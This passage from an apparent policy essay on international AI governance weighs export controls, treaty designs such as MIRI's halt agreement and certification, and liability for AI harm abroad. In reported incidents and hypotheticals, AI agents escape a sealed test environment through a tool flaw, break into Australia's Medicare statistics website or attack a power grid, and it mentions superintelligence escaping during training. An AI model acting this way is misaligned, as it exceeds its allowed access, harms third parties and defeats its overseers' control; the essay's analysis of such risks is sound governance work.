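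China's commerce ministry said preventing misuse was one of its aims, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Another is to keep valuable technology in China. Rong traces the draft partly to Manus, a start-up that built a popular AI agent in China and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed to buy Manus for at least $2 billion, but Beijing blocked the sale in April 2026. Public consultation on the draft ended on 15 November. Exporters must already register certain transfers.

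### Do the controls slow other states?

The United States has at least seven times as much AI compute as China, and AsiaOne credits the chip controls with helping to keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead. The gap by itself is weak evidence that the controls worked, since American companies already led when the controls began and have had more money to spend. Smuggling has weakened the controls. If smuggled chips provide a third of China's compute and the seven-to-one estimate already includes them, the ratio without smuggling would be more than ten to one.

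Better evidence comes from delays at particular companies. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, in November 2026. It missed that date partly because American companies had got better at preventing distillation, according to a source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The source also said the new computing rule could delay the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. These claims come from unnamed people, and Chinese companies might exaggerate the damage to win help from Beijing. But The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes companies under pressure from both kinds of restriction.

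Chinese companies are adapting to the controls. In late November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says performs as well as models about three times as large. Chinese developers have a small fraction of America's compute but have trailed American ones by only about seven months on average. The controls therefore probably delay them by months rather than years, though the November rule is too new for anyone to have measured its effect.

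### A slower rival and a safer world

Export controls do not restrict a leading state's own AI development. Suppose the leader's project has a 10% chance of causing a global catastrophe. Its rival has a 50% chance of completing a project that would carry a 20% risk, which adds a second 10% chance. If the risks are independent, the total risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%. Controls that halved the rival's chance of finishing would cut the total to 14.5%, and controls that stopped the rival would cut it to the leader's 10%.

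Controls could do more good if the leader used the extra time to be careful. In Gan's second model, a shortage of compute makes a follower take nearly three times as long to catch up with a leader that stops. An American government that wanted its companies to spend half a year on safety would therefore have good reason to restrict chips first. But the November rule does not require American companies to slow down. BIS (2026) says the rule should protect US national security and stop Chinese companies and others from evading existing restrictions. Its announcement refers throughout to "super intelligence" chips, meaning the hardware that data centres already use for AI.

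Controls could also make the race more hostile. In the *Racing to the Precipice* model, teams take less care when they think a rival's victory would be nearly as bad as a disaster. After the United States imposed sanctions over Google's trade secrets and banned Chinese AI in federal civilian agencies, China's commerce ministry accused it of suppressing Chinese companies and promised "all necessary measures", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The ministry also asked for better use of the two countries' AI dialogue. Controls and cooperation can coexist, but Chinese officials are less likely to trust an American safety proposal if they think its real purpose is to keep China behind.

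### The gatekeeping objection

A country without frontier AI may lose the benefits of the technology and remain exposed to its dangers. Australia experienced both within a week. From 12 June 2026, US government restrictions on foreign use prevented Australians from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into the country's Medicare statistics website. The US government had not restricted what American companies did with their own agents. Australia had lost the chance to use Anthropic's models to look for the flaw in the website, though they might not have found it.

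The November rule also affects countries that are not building frontier AI. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS fears that companies there will pass them on to China. Purchases by qualifying companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt, so a qualifying American cloud company can equip a data centre in São Paulo without a licence, while a Brazilian competitor needs one. Participants at the Barbados summit on AI safety asked for shared regional pools of chips. If a Brazilian institution hosted such a pool, the US government could decide whether the institution received any chips for it.

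BIS has some reason for its suspicion. The Business Times cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. It is less clear whether such arrangements were illegal at the time, and Morrison Foerster calls the government's claims about their legal status contestable. A licensing system could block such deals and still approve a Brazilian university's order promptly. Delaying that order for a year would harm Brazil because of a contest between two other countries.

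Foreign customers' dependence on American models is another worry. The June letter showed that the US government could cut off customers everywhere overnight, without consulting their governments. A health ministry that had built its services on an American model might well switch to a published Chinese one that no foreign government could turn off. Stratfor warns that American restrictions may help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. The restrictions could then make the world less safe if customers replaced supervised models with copies that anyone can retrain.

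The security case for controls remains strong for the most dangerous models. A model that finds flaws in hospital software is useful to the hospital and to anyone who wants to attack it. Every organisation with a copy is another target for thieves. If 50 organisations each had an independent 1% annual chance of having their copy stolen, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. A poor country with weak cyber defences might suffer more from a leak than the United States would. The no-harm rule could even require a leading state to withhold such a model.

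This is a better argument against handing out copies of a model than against letting foreigners use it on its developer's computers. When hackers misused Claude Code in 2025, Anthropic could study its logs and close their accounts. China's draft partly follows this distinction by allowing use over the internet while restricting transfers of the technology. Supervised use is still risky because customers can distil a model or bypass its safeguards, but a government can cut off access if something goes wrong.

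### What a state that restricts access owes

It is fairly plausible that the United States owes nothing to countries it stops from buying an American company's models, because nobody has a general right to buy another country's inventions and a seller that stops selling owes its former customers no compensation. This is much less plausible for chips, because American rules can stop a factory in Taiwan from selling to a buyer in Brazil. The United States is then preventing a sale between two other parties, partly for its own security. If it also reduces Brazil's ability to protect itself, it should help to make up the difference, just as a government that bans people from carrying weapons has a stronger duty to police the streets.

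Warnings are the easiest help for a leading state to provide, and it has the least justification for withholding them, because it can describe an attack and explain how to stop it without giving anyone a dangerous model. In September 2026 the United States and China set up a channel for telling each other about serious incidents involving advanced AI, but other countries need warnings too. A leading state would owe them such warnings under the no-harm rule even if it had imposed no controls.

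Countries that cannot examine a model have to rely on tests by those that can. A state that withholds a model from other countries should therefore ensure that it is tested thoroughly and share the results that matter for their safety. In October, the United States' framework for frontier models was still unpublished, and Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, even a close ally with its own testing institute might have to accept American assurances without being able to check them.

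Defensive help can replace some of the protection that restrictions take away. Before attackers get a similar model, engineers could use a restricted one to find and repair flaws in software that hospitals and power companies use worldwide. Foreign hospitals and banks could also apply for supervised access to the model. The American clearinghouse for software flaws already does some of this work indirectly, but it gives foreign governments no right to receive help.

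The claim to a share of AI's economic benefits is weaker, because a restriction on hacking tools is not a reason to give Kenya cheap tutoring software. The claim becomes stronger when controls also block harmless uses. A country that cannot buy chips for weather forecasting because they could also train dangerous models is giving up something valuable for other people's safety. The longer and broader the controls, the more it can fairly ask for in return, whether as computing time, training or money. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty contains a similar bargain. Such a claim would not oblige the United States to supply a government likely to misuse the technology, though the United States should still warn that government's people of danger.

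A state that restricts access also owes others some consistency. In June the Commerce Department treated Fable 5 as too dangerous for any foreigner, yet in theory its order left US citizens free to use it. A government that considers a model too dangerous for a hospital in Lisbon can hardly say that the company building the model's successor needs no supervision. Such a restriction could also count against the government under the no-harm rule, because it is evidence that officials knew about the danger. The June order concerned what foreigners might do with a model, so it does not prove that officials foresaw an agent breaking into a website on its own, but it would make it harder for the United States to argue later that serious harm from frontier AI was unforeseeable.

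## Treaty designs that divide preventive duties

Unlike export controls, a treaty could bind the leading state's own companies. It could also give different states different duties, as treaties on the ozone layer and nuclear weapons have done for decades.

### The ozone layer and the bomb

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. All parties must eventually stop producing and using them, but developing countries with low consumption were allowed ten more years. In 1990 governments added a fund, financed by developed countries, to cover developing countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. China and India, which had stayed out until then, both joined within two years. Developed and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the fund. Governments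 report their own production and trade, and may not trade these chemicals with countries outside the treaty.

Every member of the UN has joined the Montreal Protocol, and the parties have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls. Their problem was unusually easy to solve because a few companies made most CFCs and soon had substitutes to sell, so people could keep their refrigerators. Scientists could also detect cheating by measuring the air. When emissions of one banned CFC rose after 2012, scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities cracked down.

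The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, assigns duties according to whether a state had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. The five that had (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons, but promise not to help others get them and to negotiate disarmament in good faith. All other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology. States outside the treaty have difficulty buying nuclear material and equipment.

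The NPT has probably slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 or 20 states might have them by 1975, and nine have them today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left before testing its first bomb in 2006. The treaty has been less successful at getting nuclear states to disarm. The United States and Russia have dismantled most of their Cold War warheads, but the five nuclear states in the treaty have never negotiated an end to their arsenals. The treaty sets no deadline for disarmament, and no inspectors check progress. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

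Under the Montreal Protocol, rich countries phased out ozone-depleting substances first, helped other countries pay to do the same, and eventually came under the same ban as everyone else. The NPT let the strongest states keep nuclear weapons while asking others to forgo them. An AI treaty that let the United States and China continue developing superintelligence while forbidding everyone else to do so would have the same defect. It would also have to be more effective than the NPT, because a single uncontrolled superintelligence could cause a global catastrophe.

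### An agreement to stop

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group in California, wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which could take decades. Four MIRI researchers have drafted a agreement to do this, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would start with the United States and China and bring in as many other countries as possible. The researchers admit that governments do not yet have the political will, and suggest smaller steps first, such as exchanging information about data centres.

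The agreement limits how much computing a developer may use to train a model:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Developers need approval and may use only listed methods |
| Above 10^24 | Forbidden, apart from special exemptions |

The upper limit is about a third of the computing DeepSeek used for V3, a model it released in 2024. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do before training it. They point out that states have accepted limits below what they already had before. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, the United States and other naval powers had to scrap dozens of large warships. Companies could keep running their existing models but could use at most 10^23 operations to train them further.

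To enforce these limits, governments would have to find the chips. Any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. The owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Inspectors would watch the facilities with cameras, measure their power use and rerun some of the declared work to check the results. They could also require slow cables between chips. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so a data centre with slow cables could still run a chatbot but could not train a new one.

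American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve, in writing and on site, each training run that uses between 10^22 and 10^24 operations. A French university that wanted to train a medium-sized model would therefore need the consent of an American and a Chinese official, unless the technical body that runs the agreement had exempted the work. That body could grant exemptions for areas such as medicine and self-driving cars.

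The agreement also restricts research, because better methods could produce a dangerous model with less computing power. Governments would monitor or ban work on training general AI more efficiently, spreading training across many sites, and improving AI chips and how they are made. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. Officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff.

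Such secrecy has some precedent. Since 1946 American law has treated certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. But the US Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this violates freedom of speech. In 1979 the government dropped the best-known case, against a magazine that planned to describe how a hydrogen bomb works. An American ban on AI research would probably face a similar challenge.

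The United States and China would form the council that runs the agreement, and they could add other members. The council would decide by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. Only council members would fund the regular budget, so the two leading states would pay most of the cost, in addition to facing the largest restrictions.

Countries that stayed out of the treaty could not normally buy AI chips or the machines to make them. If one of them tried to build a superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, sabotage the project or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters first.

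Poorer members would get supervised access to chips and could keep using existing AI. In one of the preparatory stages, countries would also set up shared resources so that poorer ones would not have to build everything themselves. This commitment is much vaguer than the Montreal Protocol's fund, since countries promise neither an amount nor a way to calculate one.

### Certifying countries

A less drastic design would follow the model of aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets safety standards and audits how well governments supervise their airlines. It cannot ground a plane, but the United States can refuse to admit airlines from a country that does not meet those standards. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would work similarly. It would certify countries rather than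 companies, and members would refuse to trade in AI with uncertified countries.

To earn a certificate, a government would have to regulate its AI industry to an agreed standard. An international body would check the work of national regulators, who would oversee the companies. In one version, the government would license companies that train large models, each model trained with more than about 10^24 operations, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Scher and colleagues would forbid training above roughly the same number of operations, whereas Trager and colleagues would allow it if the regulator was satisfied with the developer's tests and security.

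Members would ban AI-dependent imports from an uncertified country, and could also stop exporting chips and other AI inputs to it. Trager and colleagues suggest making these bans a condition of certification. International rules often go unenforced because each state hopes another will take on the burden of punishing offenders. A member that kept trading these goods with an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate, so members would enforce the bans by default.

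The design offers poorer countries more practical help than MIRI's does. A government without its own AI inspectors could ask the international body to monitor companies for it, although it would still have to impose any penalties itself. The body would also send experts to help the government write and apply its rules. ICAO's members already send each other experts in this way. After an audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, specialists from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there until they had resolved a serious safety concern.

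Similar systems seem to get governments to change their rules. The Financial Action Task Force can publicly list countries that mishandle money laundering, and compliance with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. Trager and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell whether money laundering itself fell. They also note that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, the year governments founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better aircraft must explain much of that improvement.

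The largest gap is that certification covers only civilian AI. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack exclude systems that states build for military or intelligence use, because they expect these to need separate rules. A government could therefore keep its certificate while building a superintelligence in a military laboratory. The gap matters little if private companies reach every dangerous capability first, but it would matter much more in a race between governments.

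Certification would also be difficult to start without the leading states. Neither the United States nor China would meet the standard described above, because neither licenses frontier training. If Brazil, Kenya and the EU founded the organisation without them, the founders would have to refuse most of the world's leading AI products or weaken the standard, and they would probably weaken it. Certification could spread good rules from the leading states to others, but it could hardly force the leading states to adopt them.

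### A convention completed later

Governments that cannot agree on any of these details could begin with a framework convention, a treaty in which states accept general duties and set up regular meetings. They would then negotiate precise rules in later agreements called protocols. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, think this may be the only practical way to regulate AI internationally. Without it, the United States and its allies might form one safety treaty while China led a rival one that promised more to developing countries.

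A framework convention that leaves duties to later agreements can cause delay. The UN climate convention took effect in 1994, but the Kyoto Protocol took effect only in 2005 and the Paris Agreement only in 2016. But governments concluded the Montreal Protocol less than three years after its framework convention. Governments can also negotiate a complete treaty quickly. According to Trager and colleagues, 52 governments negotiated the convention that created ICAO in about a month in 1944.

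Villalobos and Maas would reduce the danger with a hybrid convention. From the start, all parties would accept precise rules where they already agreed, perhaps including a ban on the most dangerous systems, and an international body would check compliance. Other subjects would get protocols with deadlines. One protocol could turn a broad promise to share AI's benefits into a detailed commitment to poorer states. The convention could also give outsiders a reason to comply by making access to members' markets depend on meeting safety standards.

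This advice is sensible but does not solve the main political problem. Villalobos and Maas cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that states choose framework conventions because they are deadlocked, and that the deadlock usually returns when they negotiate the protocols. The hardest question is whether the United States and China can agree to ban the most dangerous systems immediately. If they cannot, the hybrid might become an ordinary framework convention, with vague duties for everyone and no limit on superintelligence.

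### Three states under two designs

The United States, the Netherlands and Malawi have very different roles in AI. Malawi is a poor country with no large AI data centre. The table lists what each would have to do if it joined MIRI's agreement or sought certification.

| State | MIRI's agreement | Certification |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Stop training above 10^24 operations; declare its large chip clusters and admit foreign inspectors; ban some AI research; share the budget with China | License large models, their developers and data centres; share enough information for the international body to judge its regulators; refuse AI trade with uncertified countries |
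| Netherlands | Apply the same limits at home; monitor production of ASML's machines; sell them only with the council's unanimous consent; restrict research on making AI chips | License any large developers and data centres; block exports of ASML's machines to uncertified countries; refuse their AI products |
| Malawi | Ban the same training and research; set up or empower an agency to watch for it; declare any cluster above 16 H100s; open suspected sites to inspectors | Pass licensing and trade laws; regulate any AI companies or ask the international body to monitor them |

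Both designs make it much harder for a company to avoid its own government's rules by moving abroad. Suppose an American company wants to train a model with 10^25 operations. Under MIRI's agreement, the US government must forbid it. The company could not lawfully move the project to Malawi, because Malawi would have the same ban and the technical body would have to approve any transfer of chips there. Under certification, the US regulator could license the model if the company passed its tests. If the regulator refused, Malawi would still have to apply the same minimum standard. Otherwise it would lose its certificate, and members would stop selling it AI chips.

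MIRI's agreement would restrict research into machines that make better chips, which the Dutch company ASML depends on for its business. It also promises the Netherlands no compensation and no seat on the council. The Dutch government could point out that it was giving up one of its most valuable industries to prevent a danger that American and Chinese companies had mostly created. Under certification, ASML could continue its research and sell to any certified country unless other restrictions applied.

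Malawi's duties are light on paper, but even three standard eight-H100 servers in one university building would exceed the limit in MIRI's agreement, and the university would have to move them or open the building to inspectors. Under certification, a Malawian software company might lose its foreign customers if the government failed to pass the required laws, even if the company used only a licensed American model. The certification design is therefore fair only if Malawi gets help with drafting and monitoring, and the certified states should be ready to pay for it.

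### Hidden chips and vetoed inspections

A government could join either system and cheat. Under MIRI's agreement, it might hide a data centre. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 H100 chips would be hard to hide because it uses as much power as a small city. Intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000, but it is unclear whether they could find one with 1,000, and clusters of fewer than 100 would be difficult to find.

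A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could exceed the limit of 10^24 operations in about 12 days, but would need more than three years for a frontier-scale run of 10^26 operations. Small-scale cheating would be easy but fairly slow, unless the cheater had found much better methods. Large-scale cheating would also involve many engineers, any of whom might report it, and the agreement promises asylum to informants and their families.

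Existing chips are a bigger problem, especially those smuggled into China. The agreement gives governments 120 days to find and declare all their clusters above 16 H100s, but its own plan allows two years for the smallest ones. For much of that time, a government could plausibly blame undeclared chips on slow paperwork.

The council must approve each surprise inspection by consensus, which weakens the inspection rules. China could veto an inspection of a Chinese site, and the United States could veto one in Texas. Each would still have its own spies and satellites, and could treat a veto as a sign of guilt. But a treaty meant for countries that distrust each other should not let a country block an inspection of its own sites. A related draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, avoids this problem by letting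 a majority of a 15-member council order an inspection.

Under certification, a regulator might protect a favoured company, and the international body would see less of the company than the regulator. Trager and colleagues accept this partly to protect secrets, because foreign inspectors inside a leading laboratory might learn how to copy its work. Other governments could run their own checks, as the United States does in aviation. But without access to the laboratory, they might not notice a problem until the model was on sale, which would be too late if a superintelligence had escaped during training.

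### Falling computing needs

Limits on computing become less effective as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, in about four years a permitted run of 10^24 operations could produce a model as capable as a run of 10^26 produces today. After two and a half years, a single H100 could do the work that now takes 16, and governments would have to monitor individual chips. Later they might have to monitor gaming computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

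One treaty proposal would require governments to restrict research as well as chips. This would slow the decline in the computing needed to develop advanced AI, but it would be much harder to check than limits on chips. A few people with ordinary computers might find a better method, and inspectors could not detect their work by satellite. Some discoveries also bring years of progress at once. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

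AI systems that do research themselves would make this worse. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 did not clearly seem able to speed up progress towards superintelligence much, so governments could concentrate on preventing new training. They warned that if later models could, governments would also have to monitor how people used them. Models have improved greatly since then, so the agreement, if signed today, would probably need stricter controls on existing models and interfere more with ordinary users.

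Licensing thresholds become outdated for the same reason, but an error matters less when the rule triggers a review instead of a ban. The international body could lower the threshold after comparing the computing power used for recent models with their test results, without learning how developers trained them. Setting the threshold too low would create extra paperwork for some harmless models, but setting it too high might let a dangerous one escape review.

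### Enforcement by force

MIRI's agreement would let any member attack a project it credibly believed was building superintelligence, though it would have to try other measures first if there was time. Critics could reasonably fear that this would start the war it was supposed to prevent, because a member might act on bad intelligence or use AI as a pretext to destroy a rival's computers. The council would review an attack only afterwards, and by consensus, so if the United States bombed a data centre in Malaysia, it could block any reprimand.

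Scher and colleagues reply that states already use force against dangerous programmes, whether or not a treaty mentions it. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, for example. They think clear rules would deter cheating and limit abuse. An attacker would have to explain its purpose publicly, name its targets, minimise harm to civilians and stop once the danger had passed. It could not occupy territory or overthrow the government.

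These limits are better than none, but their legal basis is weak. The agreement relies on the right of self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs". Many governments deny that the article allows attacks on threats that are still developing. Members could agree not to object to such attacks, but they could not sign away the rights of a country that had never joined. The UN Security Council could authorise force, but not against a leading state that used its veto.

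Members would also be likely to use force unequally. They might bomb a small state's data centre, but few would dare to bomb one in China or the United States, which both have nuclear weapons. The two states most able to build superintelligence would therefore be the least exposed to the agreement's harshest penalty. Trade bans, the penalty under certification, are much safer but have a similar bias, because cutting off the United States could cost other countries far more than cutting off Malawi.

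### Rules written by two powers

Under MIRI's agreement, the United States and China could amend the main text by themselves. Other members could propose amendments but not vote on them. If the two states decided in 2035 that superintelligence had become safe enough to build, every other country would have to accept the risk. People outside the leading states already have a similar complaint about frontier AI.

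Scher and colleagues argue that the arrangement is realistic because no agreement can work without both countries, and a small council can act within days when the technology changes. They also leave room for more council members. Their argument holds for urgent technical decisions, but a decision to lift the whole ban need not happen within days.

The other draft treaty sets up a council with one seat for each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected seats divided among the world's regions. Most council decisions need a simple majority. All parties have one vote each in a yearly conference and contribute to the budget on a scale based on UN dues. Malawi would therefore pay a little and have some say, whereas under the two-power council it would have no duties and no vote. But eight members could outvote the United States and China on matters affecting their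 own laboratories, so both might refuse to join.

As a compromise, Trager and colleagues suggest a board like the IAEA's, which reserves places for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. The AI board would reserve places for the countries most advanced in AI, balanced by members from countries without frontier developers. Such a board could let the leading states tighten safety limits quickly but require wider consent to loosen them. The leading states would keep enough power to make joining worthwhile, and the countries most exposed to their mistakes would have a vote before limits were loosened.

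### What stopping would cost

A halt could delay medicines, cheaper energy and better schooling, perhaps for decades. Poor countries might lose the most, because they have fewer doctors and teachers for AI to assist. If each year of delay led to five million deaths, a 20-year halt would lead to 100 million. To save more lives than that, it would have to cut the chance of extinction by more than 1.25 percentage points. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put this chance at around 10%, so the halt would have to remove more than an eighth of it.

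MIRI's agreement would also preserve many of AI's benefits. People could keep using existing models, and researchers could still build specialised systems for diagnosing disease or designing materials. However, a specialised system may not replace a general one that can read the literature, design an experiment and analyse the results. Governments could reduce the loss by paying for wider access to existing models. If the leading states want Malawi to forgo future AI for everyone's safety, the precedent of the Montreal Protocol suggests that they should help pay for that access.

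Certification would preserve more of AI's benefits because development could continue under supervision. Scher and colleagues object that no regulator knows how to make a superintelligence safe, so a licence to build one would be worth little. Certification would be enough if ordinary testing and security could keep advanced AI under control. Otherwise, an international body might certify every country involved and still fail to prevent a catastrophe.

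## Compensation for harm abroad

Liability is an obligation to compensate for harm, and it can exist even when nobody broke a rule. No treaty makes a leading state pay whenever an AI system developed on its territory harms people abroad. A state that broke the no-harm rule would owe reparation, but victims would struggle to prove the breach or find a court with jurisdiction, so most would have to sue the company that developed the system.

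### Suing the developer

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent in California, and the agent breaks into the control systems of Portugal's power grid and causes a long blackout. A factory owner in Porto wants compensation. As HSF Kramer points out, an agent is not a legal person, so the owner would have to sue the developer or whoever else was running the agent. In an ordinary negligence claim, the owner would need to prove that the company owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the loss.

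A researcher quoted in Eastland's (2026) *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* called it "unsettled" whether AI companies are legally responsible for securing their models against contributing to harm. Rossini's (2026) *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* finds essential gaps in liability for AI agents, especially in the liability of model developers.

The Hugging Face incident shows how hard it could be to prove a breach of duty. OpenAI had sealed off its test environment except for one tool that installed software, and the AI agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in that tool. OpenAI could argue that a careful company would not have foreseen this. A claimant could reply that OpenAI had deliberately switched off some safety filters and had ignored staff who warned about poor monitoring. A court might accept either argument. Employers must often pay for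 their employees' wrongs, even those they knew nothing about, but HSF Kramer says this rule is untested for AI agents.

The developer also holds nearly all the evidence, as Stone stresses. US law lets the factory owner ask an American court to order the company to hand over its logs, even for a lawsuit abroad, but the company may not have kept them. American and English courts also often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases, so a factory whose furnace cracked when the power failed would have a much better claim than one that only lost a week's orders.

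Prosecution would be even harder. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), the AI researcher Toby Walsh called for Australia to prosecute OpenAI. But the lawyer Blaine Hattie said a prosecutor would have to prove that a person or company had the necessary intent or knowledge, which would be very difficult if nobody had directed or foreseen what the agent did.

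A Portuguese court could probably hear the factory owner's claim because the damage happened in Portugal. Courts in the victims' country can be strict with American companies. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users could check the answers themselves. Google does extensive business in Germany, so it has assets there that a court can seize. If the developer had no assets in Portugal, the factory owner would need an American court to enforce the judgment.

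No general treaty requires the United States to enforce foreign court judgments. It signed the 2019 Hague Convention on foreign judgments in 2022 but has not ratified it. Ratification might not help a foreign factory owner who wins damages from an AI company in a local court. The convention's rule on injury and property damage applies only if the harmful act took place in the country that gave the judgment, and the company would argue that it acted in California.

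A lawsuit over oil pollution in Ecuador shows how hard it can be to get compensation from a foreign company. People living in the Amazon sued Texaco in New York in 1993, and the company persuaded the American courts that the case belonged in Ecuador. Ecuador's courts eventually awarded about $9.5 billion against Chevron, which had bought Texaco and had almost no assets in Ecuador. In 2014 an American judge found that the claimants' lawyer had won the judgment through fraud and bribery, and barred its enforcement in the United States. Few cases involve fraud on that scale, but honest claimants could also spend decades moving between two countries' courts.

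These obstacles matter more because the US government is relying on lawsuits. Eastland reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, think existing liability laws would work better than new safety rules. Foreigners might then have neither strict rules to protect them nor a dependable way to claim compensation.

Many reformers favour strict liability, under which whoever causes the harm must pay even if they were careful. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, compares it to the rule in many places that a tiger's owner must pay if the tiger hurts anyone. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that strict liability is easier to apply than negligence, because courts need not decide how much care was reasonable in a highly technical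 field. It also gives companies a reason to look for new safety methods, whereas negligence law only requires them to use established ones. Kahn warns that strict liability could discourage open-source AI. The factory owner would no longer have to prove carelessness, but would still have to collect the money.

### When satellites fall

The 1972 Space Liability Convention avoids most of these problems by making governments pay. If a space object hurts people or damages property on the ground, the launching state must pay full compensation, with no cap, whether or not it was at fault. A launching state is one that launches the object, arranges the launch, or provides the territory or launch site. If several states qualify, the victim may claim the whole sum from any of them. A launching state can avoid paying only to the extent that the claimant's side caused the damage deliberately or through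 gross negligence.

The victims' government normally brings the claim through diplomats, and nobody has to go to court first. If the two governments cannot agree within a year, either may ask for a three-member commission, but its decision binds them only if both have agreed that it will.

The best-known claim concerned Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor. It broke up over northern Canada on 24 January 1978 and scattered radioactive debris along a path about 600 kilometres long. Nobody was hurt, but the search and clean-up cost Canada nearly C$14 million. Canada claimed about C$6 million, mostly for its extra costs, and argued that the debris had damaged its property by making land unfit for use. In 1981 the Soviet Union paid C$3 million without admitting liability. This covered about a fifth of Canada's costs, which is more than most victims of foreign pollution receive.

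A similar rule would suit an AI agent that runs on its developer's computers, since one company controls the agent and one government can usually supervise that company. Under such a rule, Australia could have claimed compensation from the United States for the Medicare breach after working out the cost. The treaty would also have to cover the cost of investigating an intrusion, because reading files on a server does not injure anyone or clearly damage property.

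The rule works badly for published models. If a criminal in a third country retrained a Chinese open model and attacked a bank in Nairobi, China would have to pay for an attack it could not have prevented once the model was published. China might respond by banning open models, which some safety researchers would welcome but many poorer countries would not.

### When reactors fail

Nuclear treaties place primary liability for accidents on the company that operates the plant. Under the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, victims need not prove fault, but they can claim only against the operator, a rule lawyers call channelling. Even if a supplier's faulty valve caused the accident, victims must sue the operator. They normally do so in the country where the accident happened, and other members of the same convention must enforce the judgment.

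The amended Paris regime provides compensation in three layers. According to Tran, the operator's private insurance must provide at least €700 million, the government of the country where the nuclear plant stands at least €500 million, and the member states together at least €300 million. A country may cap the operator's liability at €700 million or more, and Germany has no cap. Claims generally expire after ten years for property damage and after thirty for personal injury, which has a longer limit because radiation can take decades to cause cancer.

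The United States built a similar system in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, after private companies refused to build reactors without limits on their liability. At first it combined $50–65 million of private insurance per operator with a federal guarantee. Today each operator carries about $500 million of insurance, and if damages exceed that amount, all reactor owners must contribute to a pool. Together, the insurance and the pool could provide about $16 billion.

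The Paris and Vienna conventions on nuclear liability do not bind countries that have not joined them. The Soviet Union belonged to neither when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, and it paid other countries nothing. China still belongs to neither. Until the late 1980s, the two conventions were not linked, so victims in a country that had joined one could not claim compensation under it after an accident in a country that had joined only the other.

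Weil thinks the Price-Anderson Act is a poor model for AI because its cap on liability makes the public bear the worst losses. He considers this tolerable for nuclear power, where regulators know how to keep reactors safe. Nobody knows how to do that for arbitrarily capable AI, so he wants developers to bear as much of the risk of catastrophe as possible. His objection is sound if the main purpose of liability is to make companies careful, but a country whose hospitals had lost power might care more about getting some money quickly.

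### The 2006 principles

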